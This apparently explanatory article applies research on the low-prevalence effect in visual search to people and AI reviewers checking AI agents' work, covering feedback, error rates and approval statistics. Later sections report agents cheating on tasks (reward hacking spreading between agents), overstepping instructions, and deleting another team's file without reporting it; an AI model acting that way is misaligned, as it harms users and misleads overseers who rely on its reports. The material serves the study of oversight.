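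Early quitting can look similar to a change of criterion in the formulas. Take reviewer A from the earlier example, who has 84% hits, 16% false alarms and a neutral criterion. If A starts reading only the first half of every trace, and errors are equally likely to be anywhere in it, the hit rate falls to 42% and the false-alarm rate to about 8%. The calculated criterion rises from 0 to 0.8, although A judges each item as before. But d′ also falls, from 2.0 to 1.2. The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues found no reliable fall in sensitivity, so this simple kind of early quitting probably can't explain the average result by itself. Early quitting would lower d′ less if people looked at the most suspicious places first.

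Eye-tracking studies provide evidence for both thresholds. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation to the emergence*, found that people's eyes reached rare targets as quickly as common ones, but that people were less likely to report a rare target after looking straight at it. This suggests that rarity affects the criterion. They also cite a study by Hout and colleagues in which people were less likely to look at rare targets, which suggests that rarity also affects the quitting threshold.

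Response times also suggest that people quit early, since they usually decide sooner that there is no target when targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff describe an experiment in which Wolfe's group gave people "speeding tickets" for answering too fast. People slowed down, but their miss rates stayed fairly high, which suggests that haste isn't the whole problem. Fleck and Mitroff object that people may have avoided the penalty by waiting before they began to search, so they may not have spent the extra time looking.

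In many models of visual search, people learn when to quit from being told about their misses. Becker, Rodriguez and Pontious (2022), in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, point out that outside the laboratory people often know only about the targets they found. In three experiments, they used an eye tracker to add a target near where the participant was looking at a chosen moment. This let them control how long it took to find a target while using the same kind of display. The average time it took to find targets affected how long people searched when there was none, but the variation in those times did not. A reviewer whose agent makes mostly obvious mistakes might therefore learn to stop too early to find the subtle ones, though the experiments did not involve reviewing agents.

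People sometimes report a target they haven't found. The original account doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that a person who quits without finding anything always answers "absent". *Prevalence-Based Decisions Undermine Visual Search* (2013) describes an experiment in which people could either click on the target or press a button that meant "it's there, but I haven't found it". They used the button more when targets were common and when the search was difficult. Some hits at high prevalence are therefore guesses, and misses may rise at low prevalence partly because people make fewer of those guesses. A reviewer who knows that half of the tasks are faulty could likewise reject a task without having found anything wrong with it.

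### A shifted starting point

A criterion is the amount of evidence a person needs. Evidence-accumulation models also describe how the decision develops over time. In these models, the person gathers noisy evidence about an item until the total reaches one of two boundaries, "target" or "not a target". According to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (Tai, Grange and Honey, 2026), high prevalence moves the starting point towards the "target" boundary and low prevalence moves it towards the other one.

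In the ideal version of this model, the starting point is the logarithm of the prior odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], which is the same quantity as in the formula for the best criterion with the sign reversed. A reviewer who wants to be 95% sure before giving either answer has boundaries at about +2.9 and −2.9. At 50% prevalence, the reviewer starts at zero and needs 2.9 units of evidence for either answer. At 10% prevalence, the starting point is −2.2, so the reviewer needs 0.7 units to say "fine" and 5.1 to say "error". At 5% prevalence, the reviewer starts on the "fine" boundary and can approve the work without reading it.

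If the starting point moves, people should become faster at deciding that there is no target and slower at deciding that there is one. Most of the experiments agree with the first prediction, but the evidence for the second is mixed. Godwin and colleagues measured how long people took to answer "present" after their eyes first reached the target. People took longer over rare targets in one version of the task but not in another, even though they missed rare targets more often in both. In the search for a T among L shapes, people also reported rare targets as quickly as common ones. A shifted starting point may be part of the explanation, but these response times do not show that it is the whole explanation.

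### Habit

Fleck and Mitroff suggested a simpler explanation, that someone who has pressed the "absent" key dozens of times in a row may press it again before stopping to think, and realise the mistake a moment later. To test this, they let ten of their 20 participants reverse their last answer by pressing the escape key during the next trial. The other ten could not change their answers. Neither group received feedback.

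| Prevalence | Misses without the option | Misses before corrections | Misses after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

About 94% of the corrections fixed misses. People who could not correct their answers also seemed to notice some of their mistakes, since they slowed down by about 0.16 seconds after missing a rare target, without being told they had missed it. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence has no effect when people can correct themselves. Ten people per group are too few to establish this, especially as the miss rate after corrections was still 10% at low prevalence and 4% at high prevalence.

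Later evidence went against habit as a general explanation. In 2009, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported that people often missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct their answers. Godwin and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which the effect remained after they controlled for repeated key presses. In the later hospital study, radiologists missed far more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory, which is hard to attribute to hasty key presses. Fleck and Mitroff had suggested that radiologists should escape the problem because they spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, whereas participants in the experiment took less than three seconds.

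Habit could still matter in some kinds of oversight. A person who approves an agent's permission requests every few seconds is doing something much like Fleck and Mitroff's task, and an undo button might let them correct some of their mistakes. Someone who spends ten minutes on a trace before deciding is less likely to press the wrong button.

### Expectation or repetition?

When a target is rare, people expect it less and have also seen it less recently. Recent practice alone makes a target easier to recognise, so the experiments described so far mix the two effects. To separate them, Godwin and colleagues had 16 participants search for a T among L shapes. The displays alternated between one kind that contained a target 95% of the time and another that contained one 5% of the time, and the participants knew which kind was coming.

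In one condition, the target had the same colour throughout. People saw it often in the first kind of display, so they had plenty of practice when it appeared in the second. In the other condition, each kind of display had its own target colour, so the rare target was also unfamiliar. Prevalence affected recognition in both conditions, but the effect was about half as large when practice was equal. Expectation therefore seems to be enough to produce the effect, and lack of practice makes it worse. The sample was small, so "about half" is only a rough estimate.

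Both explanations could apply to the review of agents. A reviewer who rarely sees any errors will come to expect none. If one type of error, such as deleting the wrong file, is rare even compared with the agent's other errors, the reviewer will also have little practice recognising it in a trace.

Telling people the facts also may not change the expectations they formed from experience. Tai and colleagues put 48 students in a virtual burning building, where they had to remove explosive cylinders from among similar harmless ones. During training, an average of either two or six of the 25 cylinders were explosive. The researchers then told the students, truthfully, whether the number would go up, go down or stay about the same. Students who faced fewer explosive cylinders than in training removed more harmless ones than students for whom the number stayed about the same. This shows that old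 expectations cause false alarms after targets become rarer. Because students missed few explosives in any condition, the experiment doesn't show whether old expectations also cause misses after targets become more common.

Tai and colleagues also cite evidence that people may form an expectation of how common targets are after seeing as few as ten, although more recent work suggests that adapting to a change can take longer. If an agent makes an error in 1% of its tasks, a reviewer has to check about 1,000 tasks to encounter ten errors. The reviewer will notice only some of them, and so is likely to underestimate the error rate.

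### When checking stops being worth the time

The quitting threshold could be a sensible response to rarity. *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance* describes the decision to stop searching as a trade between saving time and risking a missed target. This balance depends largely on how likely people think a target is. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a model from the military theory of search to work out this trade for people checking AI drafts.

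The model assumes that a draft contains at most one error. If there is one, a person who checks for V minutes finds it with probability

1 − e^(−V/k),

where k is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. The first minutes of checking are the most productive, and each further minute adds less. An error that the checker finds takes R minutes to repair. One that gets through costs D minutes later on, often to somebody else. With p for the share of drafts that contain an error, another minute of checking pays for itself as long as

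p × (D − R) × e^(−V/k) / k > 1.

The best checking time is therefore

V = k × ln(p/p₀), where p₀ = k/(D − R).

If p is below p₀, checking does not pay at all. In Lijo's example, it takes five minutes on average to find an error, ten to repair it and 600 to deal with one that gets through, which gives a p₀ of 0.85%. The formula then implies:

| Share of drafts with an error | Best checking time | Share of errors missed | Errors that get through per 1,000 drafts |
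|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.4 minutes | 1.7% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 42% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 85% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 100% | 5 |

This low-prevalence effect arises even though the checker chooses sensibly how much to look and judges the evidence the same way as before. As errors become rarer, looking for them is worth less, so the checker looks less and misses a larger share. Until checking stops altogether, the same number of errors get through, so a better AI system saves time without making the finished work more reliable. Lijo finds that this result is only approximate if the checker stops at the first error found, and that the logarithmic rule breaks down if the chance of finding an error grows differently with time spent looking.

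The model also shows what happens when checkers misjudge how common errors are. In this example, a checker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per draft, provided the true rate is above 8.5%, but lets ten times as many errors through. Including time lost later, the net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft. A checker who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only seven minutes.

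The result depends on whose lost time is counted. If the checker counts only the 60 minutes they would lose to a missed error, and not the time other people would spend dealing with it, p₀ rises from 0.85% to 10%. This checker would approve every draft from an agent with a 5% error rate without reading it, while the employer would want about nine minutes of checking per draft.

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked short briefs that each contained nine financial figures, and some briefs had one planted error. It could look up the figures one at a time in the companies' filings. Lijo's prompt set the loss at three minutes for each lookup and ten hours for each missed error. Given those losses, checking all nine figures is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs contain an error.

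When the prompt gave the true error rate, the model checked more as the rate rose. In nearly every review, it made either no lookups or all nine. At a stated rate of 2%, it made none in three reviews out of four, and from 10% upwards it made all nine in every review.

Lijo then gave the model 40 briefs with a true error rate of 30% and told it that the rate was 3%. It made about seven fewer of the nine possible lookups than when it was told the correct rate, and it missed nine of the 12 planted errors (22.5% of the briefs), compared with none. It missed them only because it didn't check, since it corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it. Telling the model to treat the stated record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, it remarked that the record was unverified and then checked nothing.

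The experiment tests Lijo's model on one AI reviewer with its costs written into the prompt, and Lijo says it shows nothing directly about people. Unlike the students in the burning building, who kept relying on their past experience, the reviewer had none to weigh against the number it was given. Lijo's model also leaves out false alarms, so it cannot explain why people raise fewer of them when targets are rare. We still need a change in the criterion or in guessing to explain that.

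### Rarity and time on the task

People also get worse at monitoring for signals as a session goes on, an effect called the vigilance decrement. It differs from the low-prevalence effect, though the two are easy to confuse because jobs with rare targets tend to be long and dull. The vigilance decrement can occur while prevalence stays the same, whereas the low-prevalence effect is a difference between levels of prevalence and can appear even when a session is neither long nor tiring. In the vigilance studies from the 1960s that Caruso and colleagues cite, rarity changed only the criterion.

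Experiments can confuse the effect of rare targets with the effect of long sessions, because researchers need more trials to include enough rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff used 1,000 trials at 2% prevalence and only 200 at each of the other levels. Half of their participants started with the common targets and half with the rare ones. The order had no systematic effect, so general tiredness is an unlikely explanation, but people may still have become bored during the longer block.

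Wolfe and Van Wert's 2010 experiment separates the two better. They lowered the prevalence gradually from 100% to zero over 500 trials, then raised it back to 100% over the next 500. People's error rates, their criterion and the time they took to answer "absent" all shifted as prevalence fell and shifted back as it rose, whereas if they had only been tiring, they should have kept getting worse. The changes lagged behind the prevalence, so people behaved differently at the same prevalence depending on whether it was falling or rising. If an update makes an agent less reliable, its reviewers may therefore keep checking for a while as though nothing had changed.

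## Does the effect depend on feedback?

Without feedback, the low-prevalence effect is usually weaker and often too small to detect, and in a few tasks it reverses. Reviewers have to learn how common errors are before they can adjust to it. In many laboratory searches, people learn this quickly because the computer tells them after every image whether they were right. People who check agents seldom get feedback on each decision. Someone who approves a wrong price comparison may not learn of the mistake until the bill arrives, if at all.

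Workplaces can rarely provide feedback the way a laboratory does. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking for fake IDs, points out that if anyone knew the right answer in time to tell the screener, there would be no need for a screener. The feedback people do get can also be lopsided. Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*, gives the example of airport security. When a screener flags a bag, somebody opens it and the screener learns whether the flag was right, but the screener probably gets no feedback about a weapon that gets through.

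### When rarity widens a category

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, reported an effect in the opposite direction. In their first experiment, 21 students each saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each dot was blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the other group, the share of blue dots began to fall after 200 trials and was 6% from trial 351. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group's answers had hardly changed. The researchers call this widening of a category "prevalence-induced concept change".

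The effect still appeared when the researchers warned students that blue dots would become rarer, asked them to stay consistent, or offered $10 to the five most consistent people. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer borderline dots blue.

Another of the experiments was closer to reviewing an agent's work. Eighty-four students played members of an ethics committee and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals, with no time limit. An earlier group of people had rated the proposals, and at first a third were unethical, a third ambiguous and a third ethical. For half of the students, the unethical share later fell to about 4%. These students then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the start. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching.

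Levari and colleagues did not calculate d′ or c, because they thought questions such as whether a proposal is acceptable have no objectively correct answer. The extra rejections therefore can't be counted as false alarms in the usual sense. Some reviews of agents also lack an objectively correct answer. Whether a price is wrong is a matter of fact, but whether a summary is misleading or code is too untidy to accept depends on the reviewer's threshold.

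### The same task with and without feedback

The students in the dot experiment got no feedback on their answers. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested whether this explained why the results differed from those in visual search. They gave the dot task to people online, with feedback in one part and without it in the other, and analysed the answers of 51 participants. In both parts, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% without warning. After the drop, people called fewer dots blue when they got feedback, as in the low-prevalence effect, but more dots blue when they didn't.

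The researchers then ran the experiment with 48 people and a range of shapes from rounded to bumpy. The low-prevalence effect appeared again with feedback. Without feedback, the effect reversed only among people who did the part without feedback first. Those who did the part with feedback first kept their cautious criterion and showed no change in either direction.

Lyu and colleagues explain the results by what people can observe about their own answers. Reviewer A from the earlier example, who flags 84% of faulty tasks and 16% of correct ones, would have these results in 1,000 tasks:

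| Prevalence | Flags | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 80 | 80 |
| 10% | 228 | 16 | 144 |

Without feedback, A knows only the number of flags. When that number falls by more than half, A may suspect carelessness and start flagging more of the doubtful tasks. With feedback, A also learns that nine out of ten of A's mistakes are now false alarms, and may respond by flagging less. Lyu and colleagues think people probably start flagging less without conscious thought.

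Feedback seems to change people's bias more than their sensitivity. In the dot experiment, sensitivity was largely the same with or without feedback. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* also reports two experiments, with 518 people in total, in which trial-level feedback reduced bias but left sensitivity unchanged.

### More realistic tasks

With more realistic material, the shift towards caution has mostly disappeared or weakened when feedback was removed, without clearly reversing. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025), 25 novices and 21 medical professionals, most of them laboratory technologists, looked at photographs of white blood cells and had to pick out blast cells, which are often a sign of leukaemia. The share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%, and nobody told the participants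 how common they were. With feedback, both groups became more cautious, though the professionals' criterion moved less. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly. Among those who did the part without feedback first, the criterion went from 0.04 to −0.09 for novices and from 0.37 to 0.31 for professionals. These subgroups had only 13 and nine people, so the experiment could have missed a small shift.

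In Wolfe's much larger study of skin lesions, 803 people, including many medical students, used a phone app to judge whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. With feedback, they were less willing to call a lesion a melanoma at 20% prevalence than at 50%. Without feedback, the average criterion was 0.34 at 50% prevalence and 0.31 at 20%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

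In face-matching studies, the low-prevalence effect disappeared or reversed without feedback. In *The persistent low-prevalence effect in unfamiliar face-matching*, Papesh, Heisick and Warner (2018) studied how well people notice that two photographs show different people when such mismatches are rare. According to Caruso and colleagues, the effect appeared only with feedback. Lyu and colleagues report that it reversed slightly without feedback, with fewer misses and more false alarms. They cite two other face-matching studies without feedback, one of which found a reversal and the other no significant change.

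*Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) provides the most detailed comparison. Drivers watched dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and reported whether each showed a hazard that would require a response, such as a pedestrian in the road. The study tested each kind of feedback on a separate group of 16 people.

| Feedback after a clip | Misses at 50% | Misses at 4% | c at 50% | c at 4% |
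|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 18.2% | 39.7% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Only after a miss | 16.1% | 25.6% | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| Never | 23.6% | 26.6% | 0.33 | 0.46 |

The criterion rose by 0.75 with full feedback, by 0.40 with feedback on misses alone, and by 0.13 with no feedback. The last increase was not statistically significant, and Kosovicheva and colleagues concluded that removing feedback eliminated the effect.

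A more sensitive analysis of the same data suggests that some of the effect remained without feedback. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) used 48 other drivers' ratings of each clip's danger, from 0 to 1, to estimate how dangerous a clip had to be before people reported a hazard half of the time. When hazards were rare, this threshold was 0.30 higher with full feedback and 0.13 higher without feedback, and both differences were significant. The study therefore found a weaker effect without feedback, although Caruso and colleagues cite it as showing the effect only with feedback. The participants also had some information about prevalence, because the researchers had told them that hazards would be rare and a screen showed their overall accuracy after every 60 clips.

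Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, compared 80% with 20% target prevalence in the classic search for a T among L shapes. At 20% prevalence, the 106 people who received feedback missed a larger share of the targets and gave up sooner when there was no target. Among the 98 people without feedback, prevalence had no reliable effect on misses or search times, but false alarms were more common when targets were rare. Cox interprets this as concept change. A criterion shift alone should also have reduced misses, so this is at most a partial reversal of the low-prevalence effect.

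### Learning the error rate in other ways

The low-prevalence effect can occur without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff found it in people who received no feedback while searching for tools. The radiologists in the hospital study showed it in the clinic, where they were not told after each mammogram whether they were right.

In all these cases, people may have had a way other than feedback to know that targets were rare. Lyu and colleagues note that radiologists know roughly how common cancer is in screening. They also describe an earlier experiment in which Trueblood and colleagues told people the share of blast cells at the start of each block and found the usual shift without any feedback. People who are confident in their own judgements can also use them to estimate prevalence. Someone looking for a tool among toys and birds will usually recognise one, so if they find very few, they can reasonably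 conclude that tools are rare. Someone deciding whether a purplish dot is blue can't be as sure of their answers, so those answers are a less reliable guide to how common blue dots are.

Expectations formed through feedback can also persist after the feedback stops. In the skin-lesion study, after a block of 80 images with feedback and rare melanomas, people were more cautious about calling a lesion melanoma in the next block, whether or not that block had feedback. After a block with feedback and common melanomas, they were less cautious. Both effects remained when Wolfe looked only at blocks more than two hours apart, some of them on different days. Blocks without feedback had no reliable influence on the next block.

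In the blood-cell experiment, the novices who finished the part with feedback, where blast cells had become rare, then saw 120 cells without feedback, about half of them blast cells. Their criterion stayed at about 0.9 throughout, even though blast cells were no longer rare.

### Feedback across the whole literature

The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues compared studies that gave feedback after every trial with studies that gave none, using 56 comparisons from 28 publications. The criterion shifted more in the studies with feedback, by 0.97 in Hedges' g (b = −0.97, 95% confidence interval −1.86 to −0.08). This difference is more than half the average shift across all studies, but the interval is wide, and the true difference could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

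Feedback given only as a summary after each block of trials had no reliable effect (b = 0.14, confidence interval −0.27 to 0.55). All six estimates came from one publication, so this is little evidence either way.

Another weakness is that the comparison is between different studies, and those with feedback may also have differed in other ways. Caruso and colleagues also ran 24 analyses of this kind. Two were significant at the 5% level, and about one would be expected by chance. But feedback was their main hypothesis from the start, and the experiments that changed only the feedback mostly agree with the result.

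Caruso and colleagues infer that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overestimate the low-prevalence effect in workplaces where people get little feedback. This is plausible where people don't know how rare the targets are, but less convincing for radiologists and others who know this from training or experience.

### Three kinds of agent error

None of these experiments involved AI agents, so their implications for reviewing agents' work are inferences. Those implications probably depend on whether and when reviewers learn that they missed an error.

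Some errors show up within minutes of approval, such as when a reviewer approves an agent's program, runs it, and sees it crash. Each program that runs properly also confirms that approving it was right. This is close to trial-level feedback, so the low-prevalence effect should be about as strong as in the laboratory. However, the missed errors may do little harm, because the reviewer can have the program fixed right away.

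Other errors surface late, such as a wrong figure in a tax return that the authorities query a year afterwards. The reviewer then hears about some misses but gets no confirmation of correct approvals. The drivers who received feedback only on misses had about half the usual shift in criterion, which suggests a weaker effect here too. But this case is the hardest of the three to predict, because the drivers' feedback was immediate, and Lyu and colleagues say that delayed and incomplete feedback still need testing. Late feedback may do less to correct a reviewer's expectations, and a reviewer who takes a year of silence as proof that the work was sound could become less willing to object.

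Some errors are never discovered, as when an agent summarises the research on a question and leaves out an important study. A reviewer with no firm idea of the error rate might then show little or no low-prevalence effect. If the standard is vague, the reviewer might even start objecting to wording or choices of source that once seemed acceptable. But a reviewer who has read that the agent is right 99% of the time could be reluctant to object even without feedback, as the radiologists were.

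One-sided feedback could have the same result. At 1% prevalence, the diligent reviewer from the first section raises 495 false alarms for every ten misses. If colleagues investigate every flag and the missed errors stay hidden, the reviewer will hear about all the false alarms and none of the misses. That should make the reviewer more inclined to say "fine". How much more is unknown, because none of the experiments above gave people feedback on their flags alone.

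## How rare are agent errors in real use?

Many of the examples so far assume that 1% of an agent's tasks contain an error. Published figures for real agents range from under 1% to more than 60%, partly because they count different things. An agent may take thousands of harmless actions for every dangerous one and still produce a flawed result in a third of its tasks. The error rate in the work a reviewer checks depends on whether the reviewer judges single steps or finished tasks, and on which faults count as errors.

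### From steps to tasks

An agent works in steps, such as opening a web page, editing a file or running a command. If each step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance that a task of n steps contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − e)^n.

At an error rate of 1% per step, a 50-step task has about a 39% chance of containing an error (1 − 0.99^50). Errors are therefore rare for a reviewer who approves every step but common for one who checks only finished work.

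| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |

For only 1% of 50-step tasks to contain an error, the agent could afford one wrong step in about 5,000.

The formula probably overstates the share of faulty tasks, because real errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose one task in ten has errors in 10% of its steps and the other nine have none. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but only about 10% of 50-step tasks contain an error. Agents also repair some of their own mistakes, so a wrong step doesn't always lead to a wrong result.

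Errors cluster partly because a single mistake can spoil everything that depends on it. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* describes their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on its own kind of research. One task is to label the video frames in which a fruit fly's leg is on the ground. The programming language Python numbers frames from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between the two without adjusting for this can attach every label to the wrong frame, which a reviewer could count as one error or as thousands.

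Agents that share their work can also pick up cheating from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In another experiment, agents moved on to a new problem with no earlier work to look at. Of those that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. An average error rate may therefore be a poor guide to the next batch of work. A reviewer could see no errors for weeks and then receive a batch in which half the tasks are faulty. People in the visual search experiments were slow to adjust to such changes.

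### What counts as an error

The laboratory that Passi and Singh visited also asked agents to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The accepted method is to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. One agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and counted as correct. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined the agent's method. A reviewer who checks only results would miss this error, which a reviewer of methods would record as serious.

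The choice of denominator matters as much. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, they passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating (looking up a published solution, for example). Passes that involved cheating therefore made up about 15% of all attempts but 37% of passes. Someone who sees only work that has passed its tests would encounter the higher rate. Kouremetis cites earlier audits that found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs, though those audits used different models, tasks and denominators.

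Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, publishes rates for a wider range of work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. As of early December 2026, this share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the rest of the range, up to 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two employers who give their agents the same jobs could face very different prevalences because they bought different models.

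These rates come from scenarios that Gray Swan's researchers wrote, and ordinary work may offer fewer or less tempting shortcuts. They are also imprecise. For example, the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The rates also exclude honest mistakes, so an agent that never cheats may still get many tasks wrong.

Any such rate also depends on how well the errors are detected. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to search the full record of each run for cheating. The institute treats its results as lower bounds because the model can miss cases.

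For whole tasks, the most relevant figures come from OpenAI's own researchers, who hand much of their work to coding agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much this speeds up AI research, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the estimates of how often agents succeed without human help:

| Type of task | Period | Success without help |
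|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2–4 hours | March 2026 | 23% |
| Work that would take a person 2–4 hours | October 2026 | 46% |
| Work that would take a person 4–8 hours | March 2026 | 13% |
| Work that would take a person 4–8 hours | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August–October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | August–October 2026 | 25% |

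Even in the best category, agents did not succeed unaided on about one task in five. That is well above the 2% to 5% prevalence typical of low-prevalence experiments, but it includes tasks where the agent asked for help or stopped halfway, which a reviewer can notice without searching the work. The share of apparently finished tasks that contain an error could be much smaller.

### Why an approval rate is not an error rate

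Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Users can approve bad actions or reject good ones, so the share of actions that were bad may differ from the 3% that users didn't approve.

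In the terms used earlier, however, the share of requests that users reject is

p × H + (1 − p) × F.

It mixes errors that users caught with sound actions that they refused, and leaves out the errors that they approved. Very different situations produce the same 3%:

| Share of requests that users should reject | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 2.9% | 3% |
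| 3% | 100% | 0% | 3% |
| 20% | 15% | 0% | 3% |

Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve commands without reading them, but acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe and routine.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work, thirteen times the rate for single actions. Plans may be wrong more often, or users may read them more carefully. Users may also reject a plan that would have worked because they prefer another approach. Telling these explanations apart would require an independent judgement of each plan.

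Also, the 97% covers only the actions that users still chose to review. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version have set rules that automatically allow certain commands in Bash, a standard command language. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

Automatic reviewers produce similar figures, with similar problems. In the code editor Cursor, a small model checks actions that are not already covered by a list of permitted commands or an isolated environment. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats in Auto-review mode involve at least one interruption of the user. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked. The earlier rate is more likely to have been higher because the rules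 were stricter than because the agents were ten times as dangerous.

Interruptions are also a poor count of errors. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 500,000 cases in which users interrupted Claude Code. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds about the task. Anthropic's model Claude classified the reasons, so the percentages depend on a model's judgements.

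### How often agents do serious harm

Anthropic has also published figures closer to a measured rate of harm. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data, and had a model grade the damage from 0 to 10. A grade of 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live company database. Among flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained harm of grade 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly asked for. The figure was 2.4% for flagged sessions in which an automatic classifier approved the actions.

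Both percentages cover only sessions that the safety systems had flagged as suspicious, not Claude Code sessions in general. Anthropic doesn't give the share of all sessions that were flagged. If that share were 1%, and the systems missed no serious harm, 6.3% of flagged sessions would be about 0.06% of all sessions.

Other evidence suggests that such harm is rare but does not give a rate. To test its classifier, Anthropic could collect only 52 real cases of an agent going dangerously beyond its instructions. In one, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. Anthropic also tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions, but it gathered the 52 cases separately, so dividing one number by the other would not give a rate. Gomes and McPeak had to invent examples because the worst cases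 appear too seldom in normal use.

How rare errors are depends heavily on their severity. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If one in a hundred of those were a mistake, fewer than one action in 10,000 would be an irreversible mistake. If each task took 50 actions, at most about one task in 250 would contain such a mistake.

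Collections of incidents show what goes wrong but not how often. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has 3,607 reports from users, of which a language model rated 79% as negligible or minor and 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified these reports or knows how many sessions passed without incident. People are probably more likely to report a deleted database than a clumsy paragraph, so severe errors may make up less than 3.4% of all errors.

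Harmful errors can therefore be rare even where flawed results are common. Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 tasks have some flaw and four contain an irreversible mistake. The reviewer objects several times a day, so errors don't seem rare. But the mistakes that matter most appear in only 0.4% of tasks, and players of the luggage-screening game missed most of their rarest targets.

An agent can also take a harmful action while completing its task. Faisal describes a Gray Swan test in which an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. A reviewer who checked only for more free space would have approved the work.

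### What better models change

As models improve, reviewers should see fewer errors of a given kind. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs and the newer Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the confidence intervals are wide.

A reviewer's reaction could cancel part of that gain. Take a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who sets the criterion to maximise accuracy, and suppose that agents cheat at these two rates in the reviewer's own work:

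| Share of tasks with cheating | Best c for accuracy | Hit rate | Cheating cases missed per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.1% | 0.90 | 54% | 65 |
| 4.1% | 1.58 | 28% | 29 |

Cheating falls by 71%, but the number of cases that get past the reviewer falls by only 55%. The employer is still better off with the newer model. Real reviewers usually shift their criterion by less than this, so they would probably lose less of the benefit. Passi and Singh make the same point about complacency more generally, arguing that an agent that is usually correct can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one.

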